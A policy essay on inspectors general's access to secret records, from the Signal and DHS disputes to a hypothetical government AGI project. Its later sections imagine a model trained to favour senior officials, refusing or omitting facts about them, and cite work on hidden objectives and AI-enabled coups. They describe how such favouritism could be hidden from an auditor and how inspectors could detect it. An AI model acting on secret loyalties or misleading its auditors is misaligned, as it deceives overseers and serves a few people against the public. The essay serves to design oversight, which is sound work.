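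In July 2022 the Department of Homeland Security's IG, Joseph Cuffari, told Congress that the Secret Service had erased many text messages from January 5 and 6, 2021, after his office requested records. The agency replied that it had started resetting phones before the request, and denied malicious intent. Both accounts could be true, since the resets took about three months. The OIG opened a criminal investigation, but nobody appears to have recovered the messages.

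Cuffari bore some responsibility too. His office had known of the loss for months before he told Congress, and leaders of two House committees criticized the delay. He reported that department lawyers had insisted on reviewing records before inspectors saw them. This caused weeks of delay, much as the FBI's screening had in the Justice Department dispute.

The IG Act's access clause covers records that exist but does not require anyone to preserve them. That duty comes from separate records laws, which the agency under review has to apply to itself. An IG can reduce the risk of losing records by sending a preservation notice on the first day of a review, but that would have been too late in the next case.

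### The Signal review

In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other senior officials used a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app, to discuss air strikes on the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The National Security Advisor had mistakenly added the editor of *The Atlantic*, which published the chat. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for a review, and the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) published its findings on December 2.

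| What the OIG requested | What it received |
|---|---|
| An interview with Hegseth | A written statement, dated July 25 |
| Access to his personal phone | Nothing |
| His Signal messages from around March 15, the day of the strikes | Screenshots of part of the chat, taken on March 27 |
| A fuller transcript that the White House had emailed to the department | Nothing, because the department had not created it |
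| Messages from his other Signal chats | Nothing that allowed the OIG to check what they contained |

The screenshots omitted the most important message, in which Hegseth listed aircraft launch and strike times. Participants had set the chat to delete messages after a week, and the National Security Advisor later extended this to four weeks. The surviving messages begin just after that change. Hegseth sent the strike times before the change, so his phone would have deleted that message by about March 22, two days before *The Atlantic*'s first article and too early for any inspector's request to save it. Federal law required Hegseth to forward a copy to an official account within 20 days, and the OIG concluded that he had not done so.

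The fuller transcript, by contrast, still existed. The White House Counsel's Office had assembled it from participants' phones and published material, and the department had told a court that it held a copy. The IG Act covers records "available to" an agency, whoever created them, and the department's own instruction on IG access uses the same test, so the department's reason for refusing looks plainly wrong. The refusal held anyway because no court was ready to enforce the IG's right.

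The interview and the phone are harder to obtain. The department's IG can subpoena testimony, but not from current federal employees. It is less clear whether a personal phone counts as a record available to the department, though the work messages on it probably count, since the law treats them as federal records.

The OIG still reached firm conclusions by taking sworn testimony from ten current and former officials and comparing the published chat with a Secret-level email that the regional commander had sent to Hegseth's office the night before the strikes. The details matched. The OIG accepted that Hegseth had the authority to declassify the information, but found that he broke department rules by sending it from a personal phone over an unapproved app, and that doing so put the mission and pilots at risk.

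That result depended heavily on a journalist's presence in the chat. Officials told the OIG about several other Signal groups. One official said Hegseth had posted the same attack plans in a chat called "Defense Team Huddle", which included people from outside the department. No outsider had published that chat, and the OIG could not verify the claim. The OIG also could not determine whether a system that let Hegseth view his phone from inside his secure office met security rules, because officials removed the system in late April.

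The department's deputy general counsel blamed the missing records on Hegseth's work and travel schedule. He or she also questioned the accuracy of *The Atlantic*'s transcript but gave no evidence, and the department was withholding the document that might have shown whether it was accurate. Hegseth's spokesman called the findings a "TOTAL exoneration". Defense One (2025) rejected that description, quoting the OIG's conclusion that he had broken the rules. The OIG made one recommendation, about how the regional command marked classified emails, and closed it before publication. It addressed the use of messaging apps in a companion report, which recommended better training.

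### Read-ins refused after approval

The clearest recent refusals of access to compartmented intelligence were at DHS. After the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, the OIG began examining how the Secret Service receives and uses threat intelligence. Cuffari needed access to a compartmented program belonging to an intelligence agency outside the department, and that agency approved him.

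He then needed to be read in. DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis normally reads in the department's employees once the agency that owns the information has approved them, but from September 2025 it refused to read him in. In November, another outside agency approved OIG staff for a different program, which they needed for a criminal investigation, and the office refused to read them in too. In his March 2026 letter to Congress accusing the department of obstruction, DHS OIG's Cuffari called this step "purely ministerial", meaning that the office had no discretion over it.

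The same office withheld a counterintelligence database from the criminal investigators. In July 2025 the department promised them access if the Director of National Intelligence authorized it. The OIG obtained that authorization on September 5, but the office still refused. It also withheld the database from auditors who were examining how the office conducted counterintelligence investigations.

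Then-Secretary Kristi Noem told a House committee that Cuffari could see anything once he supplied a "scoping memo" describing the work, according to *Noem denies blocking investigations, as inspector general says he's been 'systematically obstructed'* (2026), QOSHE's repost of an article from The Hill. The department added that access to classified information requires a need to know and that other agencies own much of what is on its classified servers.

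Those reasons have some force for a broad request to search a classified system, but very little for the two read-ins, because the agencies that owned the information had already agreed. Demanding a memo is also risky in a criminal case. Cuffari wrote that the department's conditions for the database would have revealed details to people who might be connected to the suspects. Mark Greenblatt, a former Interior Department IG, told The Hill that IGs give notice of audits but that he had never heard of one supplying such a memo for an investigation.

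### Live databases and extracts

Most of the other refusals on Cuffari's list of 11 concerned direct access to databases rather than particular files. In September 2025 the department ended investigators' standing access to security clearance records, so they had to request each person's file and reveal whom they were investigating. In November, Immigration and Customs Enforcement revoked his staff's access to a major immigration enforcement database that they had been able to search for about ten years.

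In several cases the department offered extracts instead of direct access. When auditors wanted read-only access to a system that tracked problems with mobile devices, an official said the department had met the request with tailored data and called the complaint misleading, FedScoop reported. Extracts are reasonable for many audits, since every additional login creates some security and privacy risk, and the IG Act does not say whether "access" to records includes a live connection.

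When an agency gives auditors an extract from a database, the agency writes the query that produces it. Suppose auditors ask for every airline passenger whom a screening system flagged last year, and the agency's query leaves out cases it later closed as errors. The auditors would receive an accurate list of the remaining passengers and might conclude that the system rarely makes mistakes. They could find the omission only by checking the database itself. The OIG made this objection about the Transportation Security Administration's passenger screening database, from which it received extracts that it could not validate.

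Some of these disputes predate Noem. DHS OIG's *From the Desk of Inspector General* counted 16 cases between April and September 2024, under the previous administration, in which data access problems directly affected the office's work. Such problems may have become more frequent since. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, by the news outlet NOTUS, reported that the department delayed or denied more than 20 requests over six months in 2025, sometimes citing only "management preference". The two counts may use different definitions, so the difference is weak evidence of a trend.

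Trump dismissed Noem in March 2026. Her successor, Markwayne Mullin, promised at his confirmation hearing to cooperate with the IG, according to ABC News' *DHS inspector general probing contracts handled by ex-Secretary Kristi Noem* (2026). Neither the department nor the OIG appears to have announced whether the two read-ins went ahead.

### Refusals elsewhere

René Rocque, the Education Department's acting IG, was reviewing the effects of large staff cuts. On May 23, 2025, she told House committees that for six weeks the department had unreasonably denied or delayed access to documents, staff and information. *Undoing Accountability* (Pasternak, 2026), written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, recounts that Trump replaced her 12 days later. Her office eventually finished the review but had to include a "scope limitation", an auditor's formal warning that missing evidence restricted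 the work. NOTUS reported that in another review the department would not supply an organizational chart.

The GAO, Congress's audit agency, relies on different legal powers but had similar trouble. It spent 18 months auditing how the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting group, handled data at several agencies. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that four of the agencies gave incomplete information and two did not engage at all. The GAO could not determine whether the agencies had protected the public's data.

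A GAO employee told NOTUS that the agency had decided against opening a few reviews the previous year because staff expected them to make no progress. Nobody refused a record in those cases, so a count of refusals would miss them. If IG offices skip reviews for the same reason, their reports to Congress will also understate the problem.

Not every office reports trouble. The GAO Office of Inspector General, a small office that oversees the GAO itself, stated in its *Spring Semiannual Report* (2026) that management had neither interfered with the office's independence nor delayed its access to information. An explicit statement like this is more useful than silence because it shows that the office considered the question.

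### Dismissals and new appointments

Trump dismissed 17 IGs on January 24, 2025, and at least four more over the following year. The first group received identical emails citing "changing priorities". Trump called the dismissals "a very common thing to do" and said of the IGs, "I don't know them" and "They're not my people". In September a federal judge found that he had broken the IG Act by failing to give Congress notice and reasons, but she did not reinstate the eight who had sued.

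Dismissals affect access most clearly when they interrupt a dispute over records. Besides Rocque, Trump removed Joe Allen, the acting IG of the agency that regulates housing finance, in November 2025. According to press reports cited by Pasternak, Allen was about to tell Congress that the agency was not cooperating with his office. The timing of both removals is suspicious but does not prove the motive, since the administration was replacing IGs across the government. Whatever the motive, other IGs could conclude that complaining to Congress puts their jobs at risk, because two acting IGs lost theirs around the time they formally complained or prepared to. A formal complaint to Congress is the main step the law offers an IG after an agency refuses access.

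Robert Storch, who had approved the Defense Department's instruction on IG access, was also among the first 17 dismissed. His office still criticized the sitting Secretary in the Signal review, which its acting head, Steven Stebbins, signed.

Many posts then stayed empty. Pasternak put the vacancy rate for presidentially appointed IGs at more than 75 percent in October 2025. *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, from the watchdog group CREW, gave a lower figure. An acting IG has the same legal right to records as a confirmed one, but may have less influence over officials who expect a replacement soon, as the NSA's IG suspected in the case of the surveillance program.

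Most of the new appointees came from inside the administration. Christopher Fox, the new IG of the intelligence community, had been a senior adviser to the Director of National Intelligence, whose office he now oversees. An IG whom the agency head trusts might get access to secret programs more easily, but might also be less willing to ask difficult questions or publish the answers.

NOTUS found some evidence of the second effect at the VA, where Cheryl Mason had advised the Secretary before becoming IG. She confirmed that she had stopped issuing early public alerts about serious problems. Two people said the change followed a complaint from the Secretary's office. Mason said the alerts were burdensome and had little effect, and that she alone made the final decisions. A White House spokesperson described Trump's nominees as highly qualified and said he was restoring integrity and transparency.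 The acting IG for housing and urban development argued that independence should reduce friction with the Secretary, not increase it. Less friction might well help an office get records, but it is a poor guide to what the office should do when those records reveal misconduct.

### New complaint procedures at the Pentagon

Hegseth announced changes to the Defense Department's complaint system on September 30, 2025, while the OIG was still reviewing his use of Signal. He said people had turned the system into a weapon against capable leaders, and he promised to end frivolous, anonymous and repeat complaints. The new procedures gave IGs about a week to judge whether a complaint was credible. Newhouse (2025) reports in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* that watchdog groups and lawmakers from both parties warned that the administration's actions would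 discourage whistleblowers.

Hegseth's concern was legitimate, as was that of the CIA officers who had complained about Helgerson's inquiries. But the changes could be particularly harmful for secret programs, where a tip may be the only way an IG learns that a program exists. Someone who works in a SAP with 40 members is easy to identify, so they have good reason to stay anonymous. An investigator who isn't yet read in may also need more than a week to judge whether the complaint is credible.

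At about the same time, Russell Vought's White House budget office put a hold on funding for the council that represents the IGs. A spokesman for the budget office said IGs had become corrupt and partisan. The council trains IG staff and runs the website where many offices publish their reports, so the hold affected offices whose own budgets were intact.

*Who watches the watchdogs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the GAO found flaws in the system for overseeing IGs. Complaints about IGs therefore deserve attention, but they are a reason to fix how the government handles IG misconduct, not to make it harder for people to give IGs information.

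### Fewer staff and fewer reports

The average Cabinet department's OIG had 19 percent fewer staff on May 31, 2026, than in December 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026). The Partnership, a nonprofit that studies federal management, used headcounts from the government's personnel office. Its average probably gives a small office as much weight as a large one. Pasternak, using earlier data from the same source, found that total IG staffing government-wide had fallen by about 12 percent since 2024. The Treasury's main OIG lost 30 percent of its staff, or 68 people, while the Defense Department's lost 14 percent, or 258 people, falling from 1,874 to 1,616.

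These cuts were part of a wider reduction in the federal workforce. Nearly 378,000 federal employees left in 2025 and agencies hired about 127,000, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), and most agencies shrank by more than 10 percent. The administration's stated aim was a smaller and more efficient government. An agency that has just lost many experienced managers is more likely to make mistakes, which weakens the argument that smaller agencies need less oversight.

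Budget cuts by Congress do not explain the losses. Piper's *Weakening the watchdogs* reports that Congress had on average declined to reduce funding for Cabinet OIGs since 2024, although the President asked for an average cut of 12 percent for fiscal year 2027.

The Partnership also found that cabinet OIGs issued 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports from October 2025 through March 2026, compared with the average for 2020 to 2024. It argued that staff losses may be driving the decline. The three offices with the deepest cuts (Treasury, Education, and Housing and Urban Development) had the steepest falls in investigative reports, each more than 50 percent.

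Staffing probably explains only part of the decline. A government shutdown took up 43 days of that six-month period, nearly a quarter of it, and could account for much of the drop in audits. DHS then had a separate shutdown, during which its OIG paused about 85 percent of its audits and reviews, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Inspector General launches investigations into ICE CBP* (2026). The Partnership's figures also count reports without measuring their importance. They are good evidence that IGs produced fewer reports, but do not show how much of the decline will last.

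When an OIG loses staff, its oversight of secret programs may depend more on which people leave than on how many. Suppose an OIG has 20 auditors working on SAPs, and each is the only auditor read in to two of the programs. If three leave, the office loses 15 percent of its SAP auditors, but it also has no one left with access to six programs. It would then have to ask people outside the office to nominate replacements.

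## Access guarantees for the watchdog of a government AGI project

There is no public evidence that the US government has a secret project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), so the case below is hypothetical. If the government started one, it would probably protect it with the controls it already uses for other secret programs. The project's inspector general could then face delays like the ten months that the NSA's IG went without access to the surveillance program. The inspector general would also face new problems, because much of the evidence about an AI system is in the system itself and can't be evaluated just by reading files.

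### Current programs and bills

The largest public program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and directs the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and secure cloud systems into one platform that can train large AI models. The stated goal is faster scientific discovery, not AGI. The Secretary of Energy must report on the platform each year to the President, through the President's science adviser and budget director. The order mentions neither Congress nor inspectors general. The Energy Department's IG keeps the usual statutory rights, but nobody has an explicit duty to build the platform so that the IG can inspect it.

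Some of this work may be classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, asked companies and universities about classified environments for developing AI, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). The program is also growing. The administration requested $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office that would support the mission, according to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*. FedScoop reported that the Defense Department and several other agencies had joined.

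The Energy Department's OIG found in *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) that the department had no department-wide framework for governing AI and needed clearer lines of authority, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. The OIG itself lacked a permanent IG, and an assistant inspector general "performing the duties" of the position signed its report for October 2025 to March 2026.

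Congress has addressed AGI more directly at the Defense Department. Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 created a steering committee of senior defense officials, which must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The committee's work includes policy for systems approaching AGI, according to ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*. Section 1533 set up a team under the department's chief AI officer to assess major AI systems by 2028 and brief Congress, according to AGORA's entry on that section. Both bodies consist of the department's own managers, who could improve its use of AI but cannot substitute for an IG.

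The Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the White House's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In October 2026 it commissioned a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force's name reflects a September order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*). An oversight law for an AGI project should therefore define the project by what it does, such as training general-purpose models above a certain cost, so that officials can't escape the law by changing a label.

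Congress also has three major bills on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. None is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*:

- **SAFE AI Act:** government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Most measures would take effect after 18 months.
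- **MONITOR Act:** developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the testing.
- **FRONTIER Act:** independent organizations would also do the testing, but there would be no binding federal safety standards. The July version required an annual outside audit, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act is the most relevant because it would put government staff next to the models. Its sponsors released a discussion draft on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. But the bill is aimed at the problem of companies policing themselves, which Representative Sara Jacobs argued no industry should do in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In a government AGI project, the officials in charge might have something to hide.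 Evaluators who answered to the Commerce Secretary, and through the Secretary to the President, would be poorly placed to expose them. An IG also works in the executive branch, but has a separate duty to report to Congress.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. One of its main concerns is that a model might have "secret loyalties", appearing to serve an institution while actually serving a particular person. The paper recommends auditing models for such loyalties and building technical expertise in both the executive branch and Congress. Both recommendations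 are sensible, but under current rules a government auditor could have trouble getting access to the model.

### Which inspector general would have jurisdiction

The answer depends on which agency hosts the project.

| Host | Inspector general | Who could block access | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Department-wide IG | Secretary of Defense | The Secretary could probably treat the whole project as a national security matter |
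| NSA or another defense intelligence agency | The agency's own IG and the department-wide IG | Secretary of Defense | One official could block both |
| CIA | CIA IG | CIA Director | The Director can stop an inquiry on "vital" national security grounds |
| Energy Department | Energy IG | Secretary of Energy | The Secretary can deny certain information but cannot stop the inquiry |
| White House | None | President | IGs could see only what other agencies held |

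On paper, an inspector general (IG) would have the best access at the Energy Department. Its Secretary may withhold only certain nuclear and intelligence information, and a model trained on published science and computer code doesn't obviously fall into either category. If the department also trained the model on weapons designs, however, the Secretary could argue that the whole model contained restricted nuclear data and withhold it from the IG. The department could avoid this by clearing some inspectors for weapons data at the start.

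An IG would have a harder time getting records from a project shared between agencies, because the strong right of access under the 2016 Act applies only to records available to the IG's own agency. If the Defense Department ran the project but an Energy Department laboratory trained the model and kept the logs, the Defense IG would have to request the logs under the weaker rule for other agencies' records.

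The Department of Defense already requires a written agreement when another agency's staff need access to its special access programs. That agreement could make all project records available to both departments, so that each inspector general could use the stronger right of access. This possibility is inferred from the wording of the 2016 Act, and nobody appears to have tried it for an AI project.

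### An inspector asks for a model's records

Suppose the Defense Department runs the project as a waived SAP, and a contractor trains and operates the model on its own servers. An engineer at the company believes a recent round of training made the model favor a few senior officials. It gives thorough answers when users ask for help investigating other people, but often refuses or leaves out important facts when they ask about these officials.

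An inspector in the Defense Department's OIG wants four things:

- the **training data** from that round, which might contain examples that reward the favoritism;
- the **run logs**, which record who started each training run, when, and with what data and settings;
- the **system instructions**, a standing text that operators give the model before each user's request;
- **supervised use** of the model, with project staff in the room.

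She needs all four because each has a different weakness. For example, she could give the model 200 requests to investigate a suspicious contract linked to one of the favored officials, and 200 identical requests that named someone else. If it refused 80 of the first group and 10 of the second, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But it might have an innocent cause, such as a security rule that protects information about the Secretary's travel. She could check the system instructions for such a rule. If she found none, the training data and logs could show whether someone had trained the model to behave this way, and who.

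An experiment at the AI company Anthropic suggests how much the type of access matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, all succeeded. The fourth team could only send the model requests, and it failed. Four teams and one model are a small sample, but the result fits the reasoning above.

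#### The tip and the legal right

The inspector's first problem is finding out about the model. The engineer must use a SAP reporting channel that need not lead to the OIG. If the complaint goes to the project's own managers, an inquiry may never begin.

If the matter reaches the OIG anyway, the department-wide IG clearly has jurisdiction and a strong legal right to records. Under the Department of Defense instruction on IG access, that right covers data in any medium. If the department supplied the training data or wrote the system instructions, it must let the OIG see them.

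Access to the run logs is less certain because the contractor created and keeps them. If the contract covers only the finished model, the contractor could argue that the logs were never "available to" the department.

The IG could then subpoena them. The U.S. Code requires the IG to give the Attorney General seven days' notice before questioning the company's engineers under subpoena. This notice is normally harmless, but it would warn a suspect if the Attorney General were one of the favored officials. The Secretary of Defense could also forbid either subpoena on national security grounds.

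#### The wait and the missing logs

She also has to be read in to the program, and the rules set no deadline for an answer.

Evidence could be lost during this delay. Suppose the training round ended on January 10, and the contractor automatically deletes run logs after 90 days. The OIG requests the records and submits the inspector's nomination on March 2. Nobody formally objects, but officials take no action until May 11, when they read her in. She then finds that the contractor's servers deleted the logs on April 10.

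The OIG could have asked for a hold on the records in March. Its staff must coordinate such holds with records officers in the relevant part of the department, but those officers may not be read in to a waived SAP and may have no control over a company's automatic deletion. Officials must keep SAP records according to the department's approved retention schedules. If nobody had added training logs to a schedule, the contractor might reasonably think it could delete them.

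Even after an inspector general is admitted to the project, she may see only part of it. One sub-compartment might hold the training data and another the system instructions. If officials read her in to the first and she doesn't know the second exists, she could conclude that there were no special instructions.

#### Using the model

A model's weights are stored in a computer file, so they probably count as "other materials" under the IG Act. It is much less clear that the Act entitles an inspector to use the model. The inspector would need the contractor's computers, and probably its staff, and the access clause doesn't expressly cover either.

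Officials could offer transcripts instead, but the agency would then choose the evidence, as with the Department of Homeland Security's database extracts. A live demonstration would be better, but it could still mislead the inspector general. The contractor might show her an older version of the model, or one with different system instructions. The favoritism might also appear only when one of the officials was logged in. She would need to choose the version, the instructions and the user account herself.

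Most auditors don't have the skills to test AI models. An inspector with no experience of this could ask a model a few dozen questions, find nothing unusual and sincerely report that it was sound.

#### A decision by the Secretary

The Secretary of Defense could stop the inquiry or deny access to the records at any point after the OIG decides to open the inquiry, even if the Secretary is one of the officials the model favors.

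The IG would have to report to the relevant committees of Congress, but most of their members have no access to waived SAPs, so a version they could all read might have to leave out the program and the allegation. The same reporting duty applies if the Secretary uses the power of "direction" to narrow the inquiry without ending it. This is a useful protection, provided the IG recognizes a quiet instruction as a use of that power.

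The President could also order the department to keep the inspector out, and no court has decided whether the IG's statutory right would prevail.

### Seven guarantees

Each guarantee below is meant to prevent a failure shown in the example. Some parts exist in current rules or bills, but no published bill appears to combine them for an IG.

| Guarantee | Failure in the example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
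| A group of inspectors read in from the start | The nomination had no deadline | The Defense IG's charter requires a trained cadre; automatic admission is an inference |
| A complete index of compartments | The inspector didn't know that a second compartment existed | Central registries exist; standing access for the IG is an inference |
| Reach into contractor systems | The logs might not be "available to" the department | The SAFE AI draft would put government evaluators in companies; applying the idea to IGs is an inference |
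| Retention of logs and saved models | The company deleted the logs before she arrived | Inference from the example and earlier losses of messages |
| On-site testing of models and weights | The law promises records, not the use of a model | The SAFE AI draft provides for government testing; a right for the IG is an inference |
| Technical staff | An untrained inspector could miss the favoritism | *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends more technical expertise in government; putting it in the OIG is an inference |
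| Written denial by one named official, with prompt notice to Congress | Officials could delay, or a suspect could decide | The Secretary must already deny access in writing; the deadlines and conflict rule are inferences |

#### Inspectors inside from the first day

The Deputy Secretary of Defense must approve any SAP that protects new and novel information. That approval would be a natural time to give the IG's staff access, because the department already has to make a decision then. If the approval document named the first inspectors, the IG would not have to wait for a tip to learn that the project existed.

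Eight people might be enough for a project with one main contractor. At least four should have trained or tested large models. The group should also include a lawyer from the OIG. The Defense Department's IG has a general counsel whose only client is the IG, but that lawyer can't argue about a compartment without having access to it.

A law could put this as follows:

> The Inspector General shall designate at least eight employees to oversee the project, at least four of whom have experience in training or testing AI models. The agency head shall admit each designated employee who meets the project's personnel security standards to every compartment within 30 days. No official may exclude a designated employee for lacking a need to know.

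Officials could still reject a particular person on security grounds, but they couldn't cite need to know to reject the inquiry itself.

Hiring would be difficult because AI companies pay experienced researchers far more than the government does. If each of the eight researchers cost $400,000 a year, including overhead, the total of $3.2 million would be less than 0.3 percent of the $1.2 billion that the administration requested for the Energy Department's new office. A project of this size could afford that, but Congress might have to exempt these jobs from normal federal pay limits.

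#### An index that inspectors can check

The index should list every compartment, contractor, data center and model in the project, with each one's start date. It should also list anything officials have exempted from the normal registries. The full index would be a valuable target for spies, so access could be limited to two or three senior inspectors.

The inspectors need something to check the index against, because its entries may be incomplete or wrong. Computing power is a good candidate because training a large model takes a great deal of it. If a data center's records show that the project used 100 million hours of processor time last year, but the models in the index account for only 70 million, someone has to explain the other 30 million. Those hours might have gone to failed experiments or to a model that nobody listed.

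This check is better at finding an unlisted model than at finding a small change to a listed one. Training an existing model to favor certain people could use so little computing power that rounding might hide it.

#### Contractor systems and saved evidence

The simplest way to reach a contractor's records is to include a right of access in the contract before work begins. Once the contract makes the logs available to the department, the company can no longer argue that they fall outside the IG Act. Such a clause matters more as the department changes who oversees SAP contractors' security. By July 2029, its components must stop using the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency for this and choose another office.

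A clause might read:

> The contractor shall make all training data, run logs, usage logs, system instructions and model weights for the project available to the agency, wherever the contractor stores them. The contractor shall keep these materials for five years, or longer if the Inspector General requests it. The contractor shall let designated inspectors test any version of a model, with settings and user accounts that the inspectors choose.

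Saved versions of the model are especially useful. If the inspector in the example could run her 400 requests on the versions from before and after January 10, she could tell whether that training round caused the favoritism. Without the earlier version, she would know only that it existed.

Contractors would probably object to the cost of keeping so much. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, so a hundred saved versions would need about 200 terabytes, a small amount for a company with enough equipment to train such a model. Cost is therefore a weak objection to keeping saved models. The stronger objection is to keeping complete usage logs, which could contain sensitive intelligence or people's private information. The company could keep the logs encrypted on site, with the project's security officer holding one key and the OIG another.

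The five-year period is a judgment call. It is long enough to cover an inquiry that begins after a change of administration, as many politically sensitive inquiries probably would.

#### A denial that someone has to sign

An agency head may have a good reason to delay an inspection. A test could interrupt a military operation, for instance, or reveal the identity of an informant in the training data. Attorney General Reno had that kind of reason for her 1998 order. The law should allow such delays but make it harder to refuse access by staying silent.

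> Only the agency head may deny the Inspector General access to project materials or models. A denial must be in writing, state the reasons, and be issued within 10 days of the request. The agency head must send it the same day to the chairs and ranking members of the defense and intelligence committees. A denial expires after 60 days unless the agency head renews it in the same way. If the inquiry concerns the agency head's conduct, another Senate-confirmed official whom the President names must decide whether to deny access.

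If the 10 days passed without a written denial, the person holding the records would have to provide them. In the example, the OIG would have had either the logs or a signed refusal by March 12, four weeks before the company deleted the logs. The duty to preserve evidence would continue during a denial, so the agency head couldn't win the dispute by waiting until the records were gone.

Same-day notice is much faster than the current Defense Department rule requires, but it is practical because the recipients already have access to waived SAPs. They could read the full allegation rather than a version with important parts removed. The IG should have the right to send them a response, including when the disagreement is over whether the agency head has a conflict of interest.

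The conflict rule is imperfect because the President would choose the substitute, who might be loyal to the same people. It would still be an improvement, since a second official would have to sign a decision that protected the first.

### Would inspectors make leaks more likely?

Anyone who learns a secret can reveal it, and a leak would do more damage to an AGI project than to most others. A spy who steals a model's weights, unlike one who steals a document, can run the model and may be able to retrain it for other purposes.

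If 2,000 people worked on the project, eight inspectors would increase the number with access by only 0.4 percent. That figure understates the risk because most engineers would know one part of the project, while the inspectors could enter every compartment. A hostile government would probably rather recruit an inspector than a randomly chosen engineer.

This is a good reason to control how the inspectors work. They should test models on the project's own computers and never take away a copy of the weights. Any test that touches the weights directly could require two inspectors to be present. Inspectors should leave their detailed notes in a safe on the premises. The OIG should control that safe, since in the A-12 bomber case a contractor lost a set of notes that government analysts had to hand over. Inspectors would also accept the same background checks and polygraph rules as everyone else.

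With these limits, the added risk seems acceptable. When a project admits thousands of workers, as the NSA's surveillance program did, the risk of leaks doesn't justify refusing access to the few people whose job is to check them. It might justify a smaller oversight team while a project has only 30 or 40 staff.

Inspectors could also improve security by comparing logs with the index, which might reveal an unauthorized copy of a model or a stolen account. This benefit is speculative, but the OIG's earlier inspections of SAP contractors had a similar purpose.

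### Can Congress require a President to admit inspectors?

If *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the Supreme Court's 1988 security clearance case, is read broadly, the access guarantees would be unconstitutional at least when the President had personally decided to exclude the inspector general.

The guarantees would probably be safest as conditions on funding. Congress could refuse to fund any compartment missing from the index or any contract without the inspection clause. Its 2015 spending restriction worked for the Justice Department's IG, but that dispute was only about other statutes. A President could still claim that Congress may not use its control of spending to take over a presidential power under the Constitution.

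The guarantees can be useful even if this argument is never settled. Most of the failures in the example involved a slow official, an incomplete list, a weak contract or an automatic deletion, and a President would have no constitutional interest in defending any of them. If the President did want to exclude the inspectors, the agency head would have to sign a denial and send it to eight or more members of Congress. Those members couldn't overrule the denial, but they could threaten the project's funding.

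A President could defeat this arrangement by ordering officials not to tell Congress either, or by running the project from the White House, where no IG has jurisdiction. Congress could reduce the second risk by requiring that an agency with a statutory IG own every contract and data center in the project. The White House doesn't have its own supercomputers, so it would need companies or agencies to supply them.

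### What if the watchdog is loyal to the same officials?

Access rights are of little use to an IG who doesn't want to use them, and a President could appoint a loyal aide to the post. Such an IG might do more harm than a vacancy, because a report that found no favoritism would reassure Congress, and the IG's access to usage logs could help managers identify an engineer who had complained.

This objection is harder to answer than the other two, but some changes would help. The eight inspectors could have fixed terms that continue when the IG changes, and any two of them could be allowed to take a concern directly to the cleared committee leaders. The inspectors could also record the exact requests, model version and results for every test, so that someone from outside the office could repeat it.

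That outsider might come from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, or from the evaluators that the SAFE AI Act would create. Two groups with separate leaders would be harder to capture than one, but each would need its own access, and each additional group somewhat increases the risk of leaks. A reasonable compromise would be to give the second group access once a year, and whenever the IG's inspectors disagreed among themselves.

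The OIG would probably use AI to search the logs, because inspectors can't read millions of entries. If it used the project's model, or another model from the same contractor, the favoritism it was looking for could also affect the search. The OIG should use a model from a different developer and test the search by planting some known examples of favoritism in the logs.

These safeguards would fail if the President, the IG and the committee leaders all wanted the model to favor the same people. The remaining protection would then be an engineer or inspector willing to speak up, and the saved logs would be useful mainly to a later investigator.
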